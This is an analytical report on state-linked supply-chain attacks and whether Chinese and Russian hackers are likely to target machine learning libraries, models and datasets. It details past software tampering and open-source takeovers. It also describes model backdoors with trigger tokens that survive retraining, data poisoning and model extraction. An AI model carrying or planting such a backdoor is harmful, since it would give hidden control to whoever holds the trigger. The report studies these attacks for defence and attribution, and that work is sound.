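# Chinese and Russian State Hacking and Machine Learning Systems as Targets

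## The 2021 forecast and the terms it uses

Developers build machine learning systems from software, data and trained models, mostly made by people they don't know. A programmer who wants to recognise faces or translate a sentence downloads free code that does the mathematics, often downloads a trained model as well, and adds a little work on top. Anyone who can alter one of those downloads can reach everyone who relies on it. Security specialists use the term "supply-chain attack" for an attack that reaches the victim through a product, update or component the victim trusts.

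Governments have attacked ordinary software in this way for years. In *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn (2021) argued that attacks on the machine learning supply chain were also likely "in the near future". He called machine learning applications "increasingly high-value targets for sophisticated adversaries" and named Chinese and Russian government hackers among those adversaries. The term "state-linked hackers" covers intelligence officers as well as contractors and proxies whose intrusions a government or security firm attributes to a state.

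### Lohn's argument

Lohn first points out that states have repeatedly attacked software at its source, because a single change there spreads to every customer. His examples include Juniper Networks, an American firm whose firewalls carried unauthorised code for years in an operation he attributes to China, and two Russian operations, NotPetya and SolarWinds.

He then argues that machine learning depends unusually heavily on shared material. When Google moved Translate to neural networks in 2016, its engineers cut the code from 500,000 lines to 500. Those 500 lines relied on TensorFlow, a library of shared code for building, training and running machine learning models, which has 2.5 million lines. In March 2021, developers were downloading TensorFlow about four million times a month from PyPI, the main public site for Python code. Lohn's count for PyTorch, the other leading library, is under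 16,000 a month, which is surely far too low because PyPI distributes PyTorch under the name "torch".

Shared parts are also easy to corrupt and hard to check. Thousands of people around the world contribute to the libraries, and any of them could slip in a flaw. Someone who downloads a pretrained model, which others have trained and released for reuse, may never see the data it was trained on. The standard way to confirm that a file is the one its author published is to compare hashes, which are short digital fingerprints. Lohn found that machine learning libraries generally skipped this check, and that those that did it often used a hashing method researchers had broken 15 years earlier.

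The motive for attacking machine learning systems comes from the value governments place on AI. Lohn described machine learning as a battleground among great powers, and US intelligence agencies have since described the rivalry similarly. In their 2025 threat assessment, as Dawn reported, they wrote that China was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030. In the 2026 edition, according to Defense One (2026), they called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor. These American judgements about a rival are decent evidence that governments prize AI, but they are not evidence of what Chinese or Russian hackers have orders to attack.

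Lohn concludes that machine learning engineers should expect "brazen operatives" to test them. He infers this from attacks on other kinds of software and reports no case in which a state had attacked a machine learning resource. His sentence on Chinese and Russian hackers cites a newspaper investigation of Russian intrusions into the American electric grid. He also writes that states have used every technique he describes, but his open-source examples involve other people. A volunteer took over a popular library called Event-Stream to steal Bitcoin, and an undergraduate got code onto 23 US government accounts by giving it a name close to a well-known library's. Lohn thinks the risks are likely to be significant but says it is difficult to know exactly how serious they are. He gives no date or probability for the forecast, which makes it harder to test.

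### Where the shared parts enter

Lohn drew the supply chain of a hypothetical language system as it would have looked in 2021. The system was much like a program that a shop might use to sort customer reviews into praise and complaint.

The shop's developers begin by installing a language library from Hugging Face, a company that also distributes models and datasets made by others. Almost a thousand people had contributed to the library. The developers download it from a package registry, a public site such as PyPI that hosts libraries. Hugging Face's code depends on Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, and most of the major libraries depend on NumPy, a smaller package for handling arrays of numbers. Nobody at the shop chose NumPy, and the developers may not know they are using it. In 2019 researchers found a flaw in NumPy that let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine.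 The flaw scored 9.8 out of ten for severity, and every library that used NumPy inherited it.

The developers next get a pretrained model that has already learned general English, so they only need to adjust it. A student or an employee of a technology company may have trained it, and Amazon's servers deliver it. The model arrives as a file of weights, the numbers learned in training, and inspecting them does not show how it will react to some rare input. The trainer could have planted a model backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In one experiment that Lohn cites, researchers used the odd letter pairs "cf" and "bb" to control whether a model rated a review as positive or negative, and the backdoor could survive retraining on new data.

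The developers then adjust the model on a few thousand labelled reviews, probably from a public collection. Anyone who found, filtered or labelled those reviews could have changed them. Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves.

The sites and networks that distribute these components can also be attacked. Microsoft's GitHub hosts much of the code, and if a site does not encrypt its downloads, someone on the network between sender and receiver can swap a good file for a bad one. Lohn regards the organisations in his example as generally trustworthy and worries more about the individuals within and around them. A state could recruit one of those individuals, plant its own, or steal an honest contributor's password. Lohn writes that anyone building such a system will find it virtually impossible to work out who shaped all of its components.

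### The Russian and Chinese services

Three Russian services run hacking operations. The SVR is the foreign intelligence service, the GRU is military intelligence, and the FSB is the domestic security agency that succeeded the KGB, though its hackers also work abroad. The Russian entries in the table below follow two UK government papers, *Russia's FSB malign activity* (2023) and *Profile* (2025), which covers the GRU, with a few names added from security firms.

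| Service or unit | Names in public use | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| SVR | APT29, Cozy Bear, the Dukes, Midnight Blizzard | Intelligence gathering |
| GRU Unit 26165 | APT28, Fancy Bear, Strontium | Espionage; stealing and leaking documents |
| GRU Unit 74455 | Sandworm, APT44, Voodoo Bear | Destructive attacks, often on infrastructure |
| GRU Unit 29155 | Cadet Blizzard, Ember Bear | Disruption and espionage, less disciplined |
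| FSB Centre 16 | Berserk Bear, Dragonfly, Turla, Venomous Bear | Signals intelligence; intrusions into energy and other infrastructure |
| FSB Centre 18 | Star Blizzard, COLDRIVER | Espionage against politicians; selective leaks |
| China's Ministry of State Security and People's Liberation Army, with contractors | Salt Typhoon (partial match) | Espionage, notably through telecommunications networks |

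The SVR matters most for software makers. It carried out the SolarWinds operation, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2021) listed information technology companies among the SVR's primary targets, along with government networks and think tanks. In a later advisory, the FBI and its partners said the SVR had been targeting technology, defence and finance organisations since at least 2021, partly to enable future cyber operations.

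China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, and its military, the People's Liberation Army, both rely on private contractors. In August 2025 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and allied agencies linked a worldwide espionage campaign to three Chinese firms that supply both. The US Treasury had already sanctioned one of the firms, Sichuan Juxinhe (Insurance Journal, 2025). *Inside Salt Typhoon*, by the security company DomainTools, distinguishes contractors that are fronts for a division of the ministry from real businesses that have the state as a customer. Computer Weekly reports that Russia's GRU Unit 29155 is also known to use outside contractors, including known cyber criminals.

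A single group can have several names because each security firm sees a different part of its activity, through its own customers and sensors, and names what it sees. For example, CrowdStrike uses the name Cozy Bear for the group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. The two firms began publishing a joint table of equivalent names in 2025 and had reconciled more than 80 aliases, according to SecurityBrief Asia, including Volt Typhoon and Vanguard Panda for one group linked to China. CrowdStrike considers a universal standard impractical. One difficulty is that the labels do not always cover the same people. The British government places both Berserk Bear and Turla in FSB Centre 16, although firms track them as separate groups, and the NSA and its partners wrote only that the activity they described "partially overlaps" with what industry calls Salt Typhoon.

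### How investigators name a culprit

Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated degree of confidence, of who carried out an intrusion. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) distinguishes tracing an attack to a machine, to the person who used it, and to the party ultimately responsible. Naming that party involves law and politics as well as forensics. British practice is to report these stages separately. In the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) assessed that the GRU was almost certainly behind a list of attacks, and ministers then judged that the Kremlin was responsible.

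The security specialist Lenny Zeltser groups the evidence of who carried out an attack under six headings: who the victim was, what the intruders seemed to want, how they worked, which tools they used, what traces of identity they left, and which servers they worked through. These kinds of evidence do not always agree, as an attack on Poland showed. On 29 December 2025, intruders attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, the national response team, relied on the attackers' infrastructure to attribute the attack in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The servers, routers and traffic patterns overlapped heavily with those of Berserk Bear, which the FBI has connected to FSB Centre 16, as Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* reports.

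The Slovak security firm ESET examined the tools and attributed the wiping alone, with medium confidence, to a different unit, Sandworm. The wiper, a program that destroys files, handled small and large files separately and skipped certain folders, much like an earlier wiper that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. The script that spread it was also similar, and ESET knew of no other active group using wipers in the European Union. However, Sandworm had usually worked covertly in Poland or disguised its destruction as ransomware, and ESET could not see how the intruders first got in. ESET said another group might have done the preparatory work, since it had seen one pass targets to Sandworm in Ukraine earlier in 2025. Both findings may therefore be partly right. Both point to Russia, but they differ on whether the FSB or the GRU carried out the attack. More than seven months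 after the attack, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed a second heat and power plant among the targets and a previously unobserved route of attack.

Confidence describes the quality of the evidence, while probability describes how likely the conclusion is to be true. The security firm Sophos uses "high confidence" when several good sources agree, few gaps remain and deception looks unlikely, though it warns that such a judgement can still be wrong. "Moderate" confidence means the evidence is credible and plausible but lacks corroboration. Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* explains that the US intelligence standard forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. British officials do combine them. In the UK government's *UK exposes Series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic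 Games* (2020), the NCSC had "high confidence" that GRU Unit 74455 was "almost certainly (95%+)" responsible, meaning that it put the probability at 95% or more and considered the evidence for that estimate strong.

Hackers can make an attack look like someone else's work. When the same unit attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, it posed as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Beijing and Moscow routinely deny accusations of hacking, and presumably would whether guilty or not, so outsiders can learn little from a denial. Outsiders can't fully check the accusations either, because governments often keep part of the evidence secret.

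### What the hackers want, and what counts as attacking AI

Espionage is the most common aim. The intruder wants information and prefers that nobody notice. The agencies that exposed the three Chinese firms warned that the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence track its targets' communications and movements around the world, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *US warns Chinese tech firms may have ties to notorious cyber espionage*. Theft of technology is narrower, because the thief wants to use the design or product itself. Under the definition cited by the legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr (2020), US law treats this as economic espionage when the person stealing a trade secret intends or knows that a foreign government will benefit.

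Sabotage destroys or disables its target. The NCSC inferred that sabotage was the aim of the 2018 Olympics attack because the malware was designed to wipe data and shut down computers. Hackers may also break into or map a network so that they can damage it later. In 2020, FSB Centre 16 spent months scanning American aviation networks, and the UK government noted only that the knowledge could be used to gain access later. An intrusion that prepares for sabotage can look exactly like espionage until the hackers try to do damage. At the Polish plant, the intruders spent a long time inside the network stealing operational information before they tried to run the wiper.

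All four aims carry over to AI. A spy might read a laboratory's email; a thief might copy a model's weights and, with the code to run them, have a working copy of the model; a saboteur might poison training data; and a backdoor in a widely used model could sit unused for years. Lohn's forecast covers tampering intended for immediate or later sabotage, but not the theft of models. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020) had touched on theft by describing model extraction, in which an attacker records enough of a model's inputs and outputs to build a close copy.

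An attack on AI targets the model, the data and software that go into it, or the organisation that builds it. A hacker who has a chatbot draft a fraudulent email is instead using AI as a tool, and the victim may own no AI at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Micah Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI system" in a similarly wide sense, which includes the surrounding software and hardware, and "AI model" for the trained parameters alone. The wider sense matters because stealing a password from an AI company takes no knowledge of machine learning, whereas poisoning a dataset usually takes some.

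Researchers had demonstrated many of the specialised attacks before anyone caught a state using them. In 2019, for example, the Chinese technology company Tencent published a video demonstration in which a small sticker on the road made a Tesla swerve. Musser and his co-authors, reporting on a workshop held in July 2022, found that attacks on AI systems had so far occurred mostly in research settings, though there was some evidence that real hackers had exploited weaknesses in deployed systems. The participants expected more attacks, and suspected that states would attack models wherever defeating them brought a strategic advantage.

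## Altering commercial software before it reaches customers

Lohn's forecast depends heavily on what states have already done to commercial software. A software company's developers write source code, and a build server turns it into a finished program. The company then adds a digital signature, which lets a customer's computer confirm that the program came from the company and hasn't been changed since. Finally, an update server delivers the program. Chinese and Russian hackers have interfered at each of these stages, and the signature does not reveal changes made before signing.

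### Juniper's firewalls

On 17 December 2015, Juniper Networks announced that an internal code review had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These devices also run virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that organisations use to connect their offices and staff. Fortune (2015) reported at the time that Juniper had not explained how the code got there, and the company has never publicly explained how the intruders got in.

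The intruders had made two changes to ScreenOS. One was a password, present by April 2013, that gave anyone who knew it full control of a firewall. Lohn writes that it went unnoticed for two years because it looked like the debugging code programmers often use. The other change, made in 2012, let an eavesdropper read VPN traffic. Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, worked out how it did this by reverse-engineering dozens of ScreenOS releases.

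Encryption needs random numbers that an outsider cannot predict, and ScreenOS got them from a generator called Dual EC. The generator has a secret internal number, s, and two fixed public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step it outputs most of one coordinate of the point sQ and uses a coordinate of the point sP as its next secret number. Anyone who knows the number d for which P = dQ can reconstruct sQ from the output and multiply it by d. Since d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, the result reveals the next secret number and with it all later output, including the VPN's keys. ScreenOS exposed 30 of the coordinate's 32 bytes, so an attacker had to try at most about 65,000 possibilities for the other two. No publicly known method can feasibly compute d from P and Q alone, but someone who chooses Q can arrange to know d.

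The intruders replaced Juniper's Q with another and changed the expected answer in a self-test so that the test still passed. The output looked as random as before, so neither customers nor Juniper could have noticed the change by testing the device. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed that the attack worked by buying a Juniper device, putting in their own Q and decrypting VPN connections from recorded traffic.

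The attack was possible only because of changes Juniper had made to ScreenOS in 2008. Juniper said in 2013 that ScreenOS was safe because it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator before using it. Checkoway and colleagues found that a programming error in the 2008 release kept the second generator from ever running in the default configuration. The same release also lengthened a random number that the firewall sends unencrypted at the start of a connection, from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes. As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's original Q could therefore have read the traffic before the intruders arrived, though it is not known whether anyone did.

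The origin of Dual EC is still in dispute. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, strongly implied that the agency had designed the generator to be breakable. Juniper told congressional investigators that it added Dual EC "at the request of a customer" but refused to name the customer, according to CyberScoop's *After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help in cracking Juniper cold case*. Bloomberg later identified the customer as the Pentagon, citing a US official and three Juniper employees, in a report reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list. If Bloomberg is right, a foreign intruder took over a weakness that the United States had helped to put in Juniper's software.

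Lohn says that others have attributed the Juniper changes to China. That is the best-supported explanation, but the public evidence for it depends on leaks and unnamed sources. The US government had not publicly attributed the changes to anyone when CyberScoop reviewed the case five years after the disclosure. In a 2020 letter, Juniper's general counsel blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" without naming the nation. Reuters reported that investigators suspected Chinese government-backed hackers of at least one of the changes. Bloomberg attributed the 2012 change to APT 5, a Chinese group, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document.

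Nobody can count the victims either. Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws, but it warned customers in an advisory, quoted in iTnews' *Can we trust Juniper?*, that there was no way to detect exploitation of the VPN flaw. An eavesdropper who records traffic and decrypts it elsewhere leaves no trace on the firewall.

### CCleaner

CCleaner is a free program from Piriform for tidying up Windows computers. When the security firm Avast bought Piriform in July 2017, it didn't know that intruders were already in Piriform's network. Avast later published an unusually full account of the attack.

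The intruders entered Piriform's network at five in the morning on 11 March 2017, through the remote-control program TeamViewer on a developer's unattended computer. They logged in at the first attempt, so they must have had the password. Avast speculated in *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation reveal that attackers entered the Piriform network via TeamViewer* (2018) that the developer had reused a password leaked from another service. The next night the intruders moved to another computer. In April they installed ShadowPad, a toolkit for controlling computers remotely, on four machines, including a build server. ShadowPad recorded what Piriform's staff typed, as Avast explains in *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (2018).

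The first tampered version of CCleaner appeared on 2 August and carried a valid signature. Customers downloaded the tampered program 2.27 million times. The added code collected each machine's name and lists of its installed and running programs, and sent them to a server the intruders controlled. The intruders then sent a more capable program to only 40 selected machines, all at technology and telecommunications companies. Cisco Talos (2017), Cisco's security research group, discovered the tampering and alerted Avast on 13 September.

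The figure of 40 is reliable because investigators recovered the intruders' records from a backup. The control server's database had crashed, leaving only a few days of data. In *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017), Avast reported that 1,646,536 computers had contacted the server and that only 40 hours of records were missing. The intruders were looking for more companies to attack, including internet providers, hosting firms and domain registrars, through which they might have reached more customers. The total would probably have grown if Talos had found the tampering later.

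Avast was cautious at first about who was responsible. Some of the code resembled code from an earlier attack attributed to China, but Avast warned that such clues are easy to forge. It also charted 83 operator logins to the control server. If one person working ordinary office hours made them, the pattern suggested a time zone four or five hours ahead of Greenwich, which fits parts of Russia or India better than China, at eight hours ahead. Several people working in different places could have produced the same pattern. After finding ShadowPad on Piriform's computers, Avast named a Chinese group, Axiom, as the likely culprit because researchers believed Axiom had made the tool.

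### ASUS

Attackers reached customers of ASUS, a Taiwanese computer maker, through ASUS Live Update, a program that comes with most ASUS computers and installs new software automatically. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found malicious updates on ASUS's official servers that carried genuine ASUS signatures. The attack ran from June to November 2018, according to Kaspersky's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019).

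The intruders do not seem to have changed ASUS's source code. They took a genuine updater from 2015, overwrote part of it with their own code and kept the file the same size. In a longer technical report, Kaspersky concluded that they had probably copied ASUS's signing certificates or used an ASUS computer that held them. How they first entered the company is unknown. Kaspersky also found tampered video games from companies in Thailand and South Korea. The malicious code appeared to have been added when the games were compiled, so those intruders must have had the source code or access to the build process.

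The ASUS operators chose their victims in advance. Every network adapter has an identifying number called a MAC address, and the malicious updater compared the computer's addresses with a built-in list. If it found a match, it downloaded another program from the intruders' server. Otherwise it stayed inactive, which made it very hard to notice. Kaspersky extracted more than 600 addresses from over 200 samples. This is not the number of intended victims, because some addresses belong to virtual adapters or modems that many people share. For some of these addresses, the intruders also required a match on another address.

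Estimates of how many computers received the update differ widely. Kaspersky counted 57,000 among its own customers and thought the worldwide total might exceed a million. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019), from the response team for European Union institutions, put the total at around 500,000. ASUS (2019) said only "a small number of devices" had received malicious code and that the attackers were targeting a very small group of users. ASUS had an interest in reporting a low number, but it may also have been counting something different. Kaspersky published the number of addresses on the list but did not establish how many of the listed computers had downloaded the further program.

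Two Reddit users had posted about strange ASUS updates months before Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019. One update was marked critical but had no name, and ASUS advised the user who reported it to run a virus scan. A month after Kaspersky's warning, ASUS was still signing new software with one of the compromised certificates.

Kaspersky (2019) judged the ASUS operation "probably related" to a group Microsoft calls Barium, which researchers had previously linked to ShadowPad and CCleaner, but said it could not attribute the operation precisely. In September 2020 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese nationals whose activity security firms track under names including Barium. It accused some of them of altering software companies' code to reach those companies' customers. The charges strengthen the case that Chinese hackers regularly used this method, but they do not establish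 who attacked ASUS.

### Notepad++

Notepad++ is a free text editor with millions of users, many of them programmers. On 2 February 2026 its developer, Don Ho, announced that state-sponsored hackers had hijacked its updates. CERT-Renater's *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026) reproduces his statement. The hackers broke into the company that hosted the project's website and redirected update requests from certain users to their own servers, without altering the editor's code, as The Record reported.

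Older versions of Notepad++ did too little to check that an update was genuine, so the hackers only needed to redirect traffic. The hijacking began in June 2025. Schneier (2026) reports in *Backdoor in Notepad++* that the hackers controlled the hosting server until 2 September and still had valid passwords for the host's internal services until 2 December, which allowed them to keep redirecting traffic. They also tried and failed to reuse one of the original weaknesses after it had been fixed. Liputan6 (2026), an Indonesian news site, reports that investigators think the attack itself ended on 10 November. The project has since moved to another host and strengthened its checks.

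Several researchers attribute the hijacking to Chinese state hackers, so China is a reasonable working attribution, but they disagree on which group was responsible. WASOC's *NotepadPlusPlus Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, passed on a published report that named Lotus Blossom. Liputan6 names both Lotus Blossom and another Chinese group, APT31.

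### NotPetya

The NotPetya attack began with M.E.Doc, a program that most Ukrainian companies used to prepare their taxes. Cisco Talos examined the maker's servers and found that the intruders had got in with an administrator's stolen password. According to ESET, they had placed a backdoor in at least three M.E.Doc updates between April and June 2017. On 27 June they used the backdoor to release a destructive program.

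NotPetya was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without anyone's help. It copied passwords from each computer's memory and used them to log in to others on the same network. It also exploited Windows flaws for which Microsoft had issued a fix in March. It demanded a ransom, but its victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying, so the demand was a disguise for sabotage. Because many foreign companies had Ukrainian offices connected to their main networks, the worm soon spread abroad. Microsoft saw it on more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine and then in 64 other countries. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs.

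ESET found that the backdoor collected the official registration number of each company using M.E.Doc. The hackers could have used these numbers to pick out particular victims, but the worm did not use them.

The British government attributed NotPetya to the Russian military in February 2018, and in October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU's Sandworm unit over it and other attacks. The prosecutors said three of the victims had together lost nearly $1 billion. In 2021, Lohn called NotPetya the costliest cyber attack up to then. The attribution is much firmer than in any of the Chinese cases above, because the prosecutors named individual officers and described what each had done.

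### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes a program called Orion that large organisations use to monitor their networks. According to the company's timeline, the hackers were in its systems by September 2019. That autumn they practised by inserting harmless code, and in February 2020 they began adding a backdoor. SolarWinds has not established for certain how they got in.

The hackers tampered with SolarWinds' Orion software while the build server was compiling it. CrowdStrike, which helped with the investigation, found a program on the server that waited for a new build of Orion to begin, replaced one source file with a tampered version, and restored the original afterwards. A developer looking at the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the compromised software, and customers began receiving it in March 2020.

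Once installed, the backdoor waited up to two weeks before sending the hackers the name of the victim's network, and they then decided whether to continue the attack. SolarWinds told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in December 2020 that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the tampered versions. In May 2021 it estimated that the hackers had used the backdoor to break into fewer than 100 customers. The White House had earlier counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as victims of the campaign. That count may include some that the hackers reached in other ways, since the operation used several suppliers, as CyberScoop notes.

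The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. The US government formally attributed the operation to the SVR in April 2021.

### How many copies the hackers used

The table compares the number of altered copies with the number of victims the hackers later exploited. The percentages are calculated from the reported figures. For ASUS, they are based on the number of intended targets, because nobody has established how many of those the hackers reached.

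| Case | Copies delivered | Victims exploited | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper | Every device running the affected releases; total unknown | Unknown; use of the VPN flaw leaves no trace | Cannot be calculated |
| CCleaner | 2.27 million downloads | 40 PCs | 0.0018%, or 1 in 57,000 |
| ASUS | 500,000 to over 1 million PCs (estimates) | Unknown; 600 to 660 addresses targeted | About 0.06% to 0.13% targeted |
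| Notepad++ | Selected users only; total unknown | Unknown | Cannot be calculated |
| NotPetya | Total unknown | Every machine on which the worm ran successfully | Close to 100%, by design |
| SolarWinds | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Fewer than 100 customers | About 0.6%, or 1 in 180 |

The shares for CCleaner and SolarWinds are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of computers and the second is a share of organisations, each of which may have thousands of computers. Both counts were also made after the operations had been discovered, so they don't show whether the hackers intended to go further.

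Spies who altered commercial software reached many computers to get into a few, and leaving the rest alone made them harder to catch. They chose their targets at different stages. The CCleaner and SolarWinds operators chose after looking at what their code sent back, the ASUS operators built a list of targets into the update, and the Notepad++ hackers sent the malicious file only to the users they wanted. In the Juniper case, the eavesdropper could exploit only the traffic it could intercept. The saboteurs behind NotPetya, by contrast, had no reason to stay hidden once the worm was loose, and let it destroy whatever it reached.

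A company that installed software altered for espionage was unlikely to be a victim unless it had something the hackers wanted. An AI laboratory might well have been a target, because the hackers who altered CCleaner, a household utility, used it to get into technology companies.

### Companies that ship machine learning software

None of the six operations altered a machine learning product, but the same methods would work against one because the companies that make these products also have developers' computers, build servers, signing certificates and update servers. Nvidia, for example, distributes drivers and closed-source libraries for the chips that train and run most large models. Someone who altered those files before Nvidia signed them could reach servers holding model weights and training data, and could use the CCleaner method to choose which laboratories to target.

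Lohn rightly criticizes machine learning libraries for often failing to check hashes, but checking them would have stopped only some of these attacks. A proper check would have stopped the Notepad++ hackers, who substituted their own file for the genuine one, but not the attacks on Juniper, CCleaner or SolarWinds, in which the vendor itself published the altered program and would have published a matching hash.

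Tampering is harder to detect in a machine learning model than in ordinary software. The Juniper change resembles a model backdoor, since the intruders altered a few numbers, the product still passed its tests, and only someone with secret knowledge could exploit the result. Juniper could compare the altered Q with the original, and a company can similarly compare a model file with a trusted copy, but that does not help if someone interfered during training and no clean version ever existed. With ordinary software, the company can also recompile the source code on a clean machine and compare the results, which can expose tampering like that at SolarWinds. Retraining a large model is far more expensive and often does not produce exactly the same weights.

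The comparison with commercial software also fails for models that customers use over the internet. A chatbot's customers receive answers without installing the model, so altering it would not give an intruder control of their computers unless they ran code that the model had written. The provider could also replace the altered model on its own servers at once, whereas Avast had to get a clean version of CCleaner onto its customers' machines.

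An intruder may not need to break into a company to alter the open-source libraries central to Lohn's forecast, because outsiders can contribute code to them.

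## Planting malicious code in open-source projects and machine learning libraries

An open-source project publishes its source code and lets anyone propose changes. Its maintainers decide which changes to accept, then upload releases to a registry such as PyPI or, for JavaScript, npm. Most people who download a release never read the code. An attacker can steal a maintainer's access, become a trusted maintainer, or publish a separate package with a name easily confused with the project's.

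### Stolen accounts, trusted volunteers and confusing names

Stealing access is the most direct method. In 2018, as Lohn recounts, an attacker stole the password of the author of SSH Decorator, a Python library for making secure connections between computers. The attacker changed the code to send out the secret keys protecting those connections. Users had little reason to suspect the new version because it came from the same account as the old ones.

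An attacker took over event-stream, a JavaScript library with two million downloads a week, without stealing a password. Its overworked author had tired of it and handed it to the attacker, who had volunteered to help. The attacker soon made event-stream depend on another package that contained encrypted malicious code. The code could decrypt itself only inside Copay, a Bitcoin wallet, where it collected the information needed to empty customers' accounts. It did not harm anyone else who downloaded it. The spies who altered CCleaner also singled out a few victims among millions of downloads.

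Security specialists call the use of a confusable name "typosquatting". The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or gain anyone's trust, and just waits for people to mistype or misremember a name. Lohn cites at least 40 cases on PyPI between 2017 and 2020, and one squatter got more than half a million downloads of malicious code. The undergraduate who got his code onto US government accounts in 2016 also reached two military accounts.

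### The XZ Utils backdoor

The most patient known attempt to become a trusted maintainer targeted XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to Lasse Collin, who maintained the project alone. Other accounts complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. Many investigators think those accounts belonged to the same operation. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing the project's releases, and in February 2024 published one with a backdoor.

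The backdoor targeted the program that administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. Several Linux distributions had modified that program to load XZ's library, which it does not otherwise need. Once loaded, the malicious code interfered with the login check and let the holder of one private key run commands on the server. The backdoor was useless to anyone else, as was the number that intruders changed in Juniper's firewalls.

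Jia Tan disguised most of the malicious code as compressed test files. The instructions that activated it were in the packaged release but missing from the source code on GitHub, so even a careful reader of that code would not have seen the whole attack. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the malicious code because logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. He disclosed it on 29 March 2024, when it had reached mainly test and early-release versions of Linux.

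Many researchers suspect a state was responsible, since few criminals would work for more than two years without income, but the evidence is too weak to justify naming China, Russia or any other state. Most of Jia Tan's changes carried a time zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which fits China, but a few carried Eastern European time, and anyone can change a computer's clock. Some researchers thought the working hours and holidays fitted Eastern Europe better, and one suggested Russia's SVR was responsible. These clues are weaker than those that divided investigators over the attack on Poland's power plants.

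Jia Tan planted malicious code in XZ Utils, as Lohn feared a contributor might do to a machine learning library. XZ Utils is not a machine learning library, though most servers that train large models run Linux.

### Contributors with ties to foreign states

In August 2025 Strider Technologies, an American firm that tracks economic espionage, claimed to have found people in a position to insert backdoors into major open-source software. Defense One's *Malicious states are working to weaponize open-source software* reports that the firm concluded hackers affiliated with China, Russia and North Korea were covertly working to do so.

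Strider used a screening tool to look for contributors with links to those countries. It said that more than 20% of the contributors to openvino-genai, a project that lets AI models run on consumer devices, had connections or work relationships that count as national security risks. One had worked for MFI Soft and another for Positive Technologies, two Russian companies under US sanctions. Strider also examined treelib, a Python package for handling tree-shaped data, with about 878,000 downloads. Its owner had contributed to it 154 times and had worked at Alibaba Cloud since 2022. Defense One describes Alibaba Cloud as known for sharing software flaws with a Chinese government intelligence database. Chinese institutions, including the telecommunications company Huawei, had funded the owner's research.

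Strider did not disclose how it connected the accounts to real people and their careers, so outsiders cannot check the matches. Even if every match is correct, the findings show only where people have worked and studied. Defense One calls the contributors "malicious users" but describes no malicious code that any of them wrote. Strider's chief executive, Greg Levesque, said that individuals were "lying in wait", but a list of former employers cannot support a claim about their intentions.

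Some of the numbers also have an innocent explanation. Intel maintains openvino-genai and employed many engineers in Russia until 2022, so one would expect many of the project's contributors to have worked there. A similar search of almost any large AI project would find people who had studied or worked in China.

These ties are still worth knowing about because a government can pressure someone who lives under its laws or works for a company that depends on it. A maintainer with publishing rights would be more useful to that government than an occasional contributor. But Strider's method works best on people who use traceable identities. Jia Tan had no known employer, university or address, so a search for suspicious affiliations would probably have found nothing.

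### How many people download the libraries

Lohn used download counts from PyPI, which he collected on 7 March 2021, to show how many developers relied on a few libraries.

| Library, as Lohn named it | Daily downloads | Monthly downloads |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 71,505 | 4,049,612 |
| SkLearn | 36,354 | 1,629,054 |
| Keras | 21,888 | 1,372,776 |
| PyTorch | 379 | 15,798 |
| PaddlePaddle | 22 | 4,283 |

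The monthly figures are a better guide than the daily ones. TensorFlow's monthly count is 57 times its daily count, rather than the expected 30 or so, perhaps because the daily count is for 7 March 2021, which fell on a weekend.

PyTorch's count is almost certainly for the wrong package, since the library's name on PyPI is "torch". The "pytorch" package is a placeholder that shows an error message directing developers to "torch". Lohn doesn't give the exact names he looked up, but 15,798 a month is a plausible number of mistaken attempts to install it. Counts for either name would have left out downloads from PyTorch's own website. His SkLearn figure may also be for the wrong package, because the library's name on PyPI is "scikit-learn", and "sklearn" was then a stub that installed it.

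The mistaken count still gives a rough idea of what typosquatting could achieve. If a criminal had registered "pytorch" first, those 15,798 monthly downloads would have delivered whatever the criminal put there.

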